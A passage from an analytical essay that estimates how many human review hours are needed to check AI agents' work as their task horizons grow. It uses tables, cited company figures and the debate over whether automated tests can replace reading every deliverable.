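Using more than one grader multiplies the hours again. If two graders review each deliverable and a third settles disagreements, each deliverable needs about 2.3 reviews on average, assuming graders agree as often as they did in GDPval. The table shows the human hours needed for one accepted deliverable at a 50% success rate.

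| Growth exponent | 40-hour task, one grader | 400-hour task, one grader | 40-hour task, up to three graders | 400-hour task, up to three graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 21 | 17 | 49 |
| 1 | 17 | 158 | 38 | 360 |
| 1.25 | 25 | 435 | 58 | 1,000 |

With an exponent of 1.25, the firm would spend 435 hours on review to get one good 400-hour deliverable, so it should give the job to a person. With an exponent of 1 and up to three graders, review takes almost as long as doing the job, at either length.

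The right value of w varies a lot with the work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks but only 25% of complex inference coding tasks, which implies 1.3 and 4 reviews per success. The value of w also changes quickly. When the *Remote Labor Index* came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of its freelance projects, so graders reviewed 40 for each one they accepted. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reprinted by Human Progress, reports 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, or about six reviews per acceptance. At 20 minutes a review, the time one grader spends per accepted project has fallen from about 13 hours to 2.

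Retries may help less than 1/w suggests, because some tasks fail every time. In METR's tests, about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon did. Suppose another third always succeed and the rest succeed half the time. The firm would then need two reviews per accepted deliverable if it tried each task once. Allowing a second attempt after a failure would raise the average to 2.6, and allowing a third would raise it to 3.1, because a growing share of reviews would go to tasks the agent can't do. But reviewers often reject bad work quickly. If a rejection took a quarter as long as a full review, the 17 hours in the table would fall to about 10.

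### Longer tasks and more work

So far the projection has followed a single deliverable. The firm's total also depends on how many it receives. If agents do W hours of work a month in tasks of length L, there are W/L tasks, and reviewing each of them once takes

W × (k/L + aL^(b−1))

hours, where a is 1.32/6.73^b. Suppose the firm delegates 20 jobs of 40 hours each month, or 800 hours of work. It could later delegate the same 800 hours as two long jobs, or keep delegating 20 jobs and get ten times as much done.

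| Growth exponent | 20 jobs of 40 hours | 2 jobs of 400 hours | 20 jobs of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 hours | 21 hours | 214 hours |
| 1 | 167 hours | 158 hours | 1,580 hours |
| 1.25 | 255 hours | 437 hours | 4,370 hours |

With b at 1, longer tasks alone reduce total review time slightly, because the reviewer learns the context twice instead of 20 times. The firm goes from one full-time reviewer to ten because it delegates ten times as much work. If it has only one reviewer, she can approve about 800 hours of work a month whether it arrives as 20 jobs or two, so the agents' longer time horizon doesn't by itself let her approve more.

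The volume of code changes is growing quickly at AI companies. Lee (2026), in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, cites Anthropic's report that the number of changes its engineering organization merged each day rose from roughly 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. The number doubled about every five weeks, much faster than the time horizon doubles. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each change (an invented figure), each day's changes would have required about 26 full-time reviewers in May and more than 300 in September.

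Counts of changes are a poor measure of W, though, because agents may split their work more finely or write more code than a person would for the same result. METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by Thomas Kwa based on another Anthropic figure, that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa infers that coding agents have made individual researchers a little over twice as productive. If that is right, a company that reads all its code has to read eight times as much while making perhaps twice as much progress.

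OpenAI's own estimate is closer to the quantity used in the formula. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company estimates its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work. At a review ratio of 0.2, reviewing all of that work would take 60% of the researchers' time, and at a ratio of one third it would take all of their time.

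### How the result changes with slower growth or more outcome checks

The next table gives average review hours per deliverable after a year, starting from 40-hour tasks. Seven months is the original doubling time from METR (2026), and 14 months represents a sharp slowdown. The last two columns assume that a share of the deliverables have an outcome check that covers everything important, so a person spends only half an hour reviewing each of those.

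| Doubling time | Task length after a year | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.25 | b = 1, half have a check | b = 1, 90% have a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 400 hours | 10.7 | 79 | 218 | 40 | 8.3 |
| 7 months | 131 hours | 6.3 | 26 | 55 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 14 months | 72 hours | 4.8 | 15 | 26 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| No growth | 40 hours | 3.7 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

The exponent affects projected review hours the most, changing them about twentyfold at the current pace of growth. If task lengths went back to doubling every seven months, the hours would fall by about two thirds. Checks that cover 90% of the work would offset a year of growth, but the table leaves out the time to build them, which can also rise with the size of the job.

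Errors in the horizon data matter less. If b is 1, a 10% change in the doubling time, more than any of ErnestScribbler's reanalyses produced, would put the review time between 65 and 103 hours. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would put it between 35 and 181 hours. The firm therefore has more reason to check whether its "40-hour" jobs really are 40-hour jobs than to refine the doubling time.

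The table also treats task length and the share of checkable work as unrelated, though they are probably linked. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) has driven progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The longest tasks agents can do may therefore be those that need the least reading. Suppose half of a firm's work is checkable and grows to 400 hours per task, while the other half doubles in length every seven months and reaches 131 hours. The average review then takes 13 hours, compared with 40 if tasks in both halves grew to 400 hours.

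### Human hours on a fixed task

The projection holds the review formula fixed while agents improve, but a better agent may also need less human time for a task of the same length. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured this directly. Participants all had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, and each had eight hours of active human time. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

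People with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times faster. People were randomly assigned to models, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of staff who chose their own. The times include only active human work, not the hours when the agent worked alone.

If review time fell by the same factor, the 79-hour review would take about 43 hours. Offsetting a tenfold increase in task length would take nearly four such improvements within a year. The pilot doesn't show that review time fell this much, because the 4.4 hours include choosing approaches and instructing the model as well as checking its work. A large saving was also more likely on this task, since anyone can check that a script is faster by timing it. METR compared two AI models, so the 1.8 doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over working without it.

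### The dispute over verification costs

People who expect human verification to become the main cost of AI work base their argument on reading speed. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that a senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in seconds, and people read no faster. Lee, whose company sells software for managing this problem, gives the example of a change that takes an agent 20 minutes and then waits three days for review.

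The available cost figures partly support them. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026) reports McKinsey's example of a bank's customer-service task, in which human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of variable running costs and AI tokens for 20 to 25%. The difference was even larger for GDPval's tasks, where the reviewer's time cost $86 and GPT-5 cost less than a dollar.

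Agents that run for hours can cost much more. Udinmwen reports compute bills of up to $23,000 a day for individual researchers who use coding agents. A reviewer paid $150 an hour earns $1,200 in an eight-hour day, so at $23,000 a day, compute costs far more than review even if review takes the whole day.

Oversight's share of costs can also rise while review time stays the same. If token prices halved in the bank example, oversight would rise to about 82% of variable costs with no change in review hours. A firm worried about running out of reviewers should therefore track review hours rather than oversight's share of costs.

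*We spent 2 hours working in the future* (Kwa, 2026) describes a game in which three METR researchers planned two days of their own work as if they had agents with a 200-hour time horizon. On tasks near the agents' limit, the players spent all their time checking the work, and on easier tasks they spent it understanding the results. Most of them guessed that they would get three to five times as much done as with the agents of February 2026, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

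Using the lower guess, Kwa calculated that people's speed would grow with the horizon to the power of 0.39, so a tenfold longer horizon would make them about 2.5 times as fast. Kwa also sketched a future project that takes 42 days but includes only about eight hours of agent work. Internal and outside reviews take up 22 of those days, most of them spent waiting, so adding reviewers would help only if it shortened the queue. These are researchers' guesses about agents they didn't have, and Kwa warns that they may overstate how much would get done.

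The other side expects agents to take over most of the checking. In *Agentic Verification* (2026), published four months after the argument about reading speed, Osmani points out that agents have also made tests easy to produce. A person is still responsible for what the firm releases, but reviews evidence that the program works instead of reading every line. When an agent replaces an existing system, for instance, Osmani recommends comparing the old and new versions on random inputs, as the engineer does with the trading program. Kwa similarly expects an agent's most valuable output to be evidence that its code meets the specification, such as tests or a note showing where the code implements each line of the design.

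Better reliability would also reduce review time. OpenAI reports that its agents are taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If the time horizon rose to 400 hours but the firm kept delegating 40-hour jobs, the success rate on those jobs would rise from 50% to 93% under Ord's constant-hazard model. With b at 1, the review time per accepted job would fall from 17 hours to 9. It couldn't fall much further if the engineer still read every job. If she read only one in four, she would average about two hours per job, but roughly one job in twenty would be faulty and go out unread. The firm might accept that risk for internal tools but not for software that places trades.

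This side's case depends on checks that measure what the firm wants. About half of the AI fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests weren't good enough to merge, and automated judges can fail as models change. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and set its threshold to match human graders on four earlier models, whose work the graders had accepted 3.3% of the time. The same judge accepted far too much of the work of two newer models. A firm that replaced its graders with such a judge would need to check it against people after every new model.

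Even perfect checks leave some human work. Liang adds a measure of verifiability, v, which runs from 0 when only a person can judge the work to 1 when a computer can check all of it. Human effort per decision is then

ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

where ν is again the share of decisions that are novel. The 0.8 is an assumed rate at which agents use automatic checks to correct themselves. If 30% of decisions are novel, effort falls from 0.37 per decision with no automatic checking to 0.08 with complete checking. That is a reduction of almost 80%, but the total still grows in proportion to the work, because a test can't tell the agent what the person wants.

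Both sides could be right, since review time per job can fall while a firm's total rises. The total falls only if review time per hour of agent work falls faster than the amount of work grows. If a firm's agents do twice as much work every six months, review time per hour of work has to halve every six months just to keep the same number of reviewers. Outcome checks could reduce it that quickly for rewrites like the trading program, at least for a few years. Nobody has a comparable check for research plans and strategies, so human review will probably continue to limit how much of that work the firm can use.
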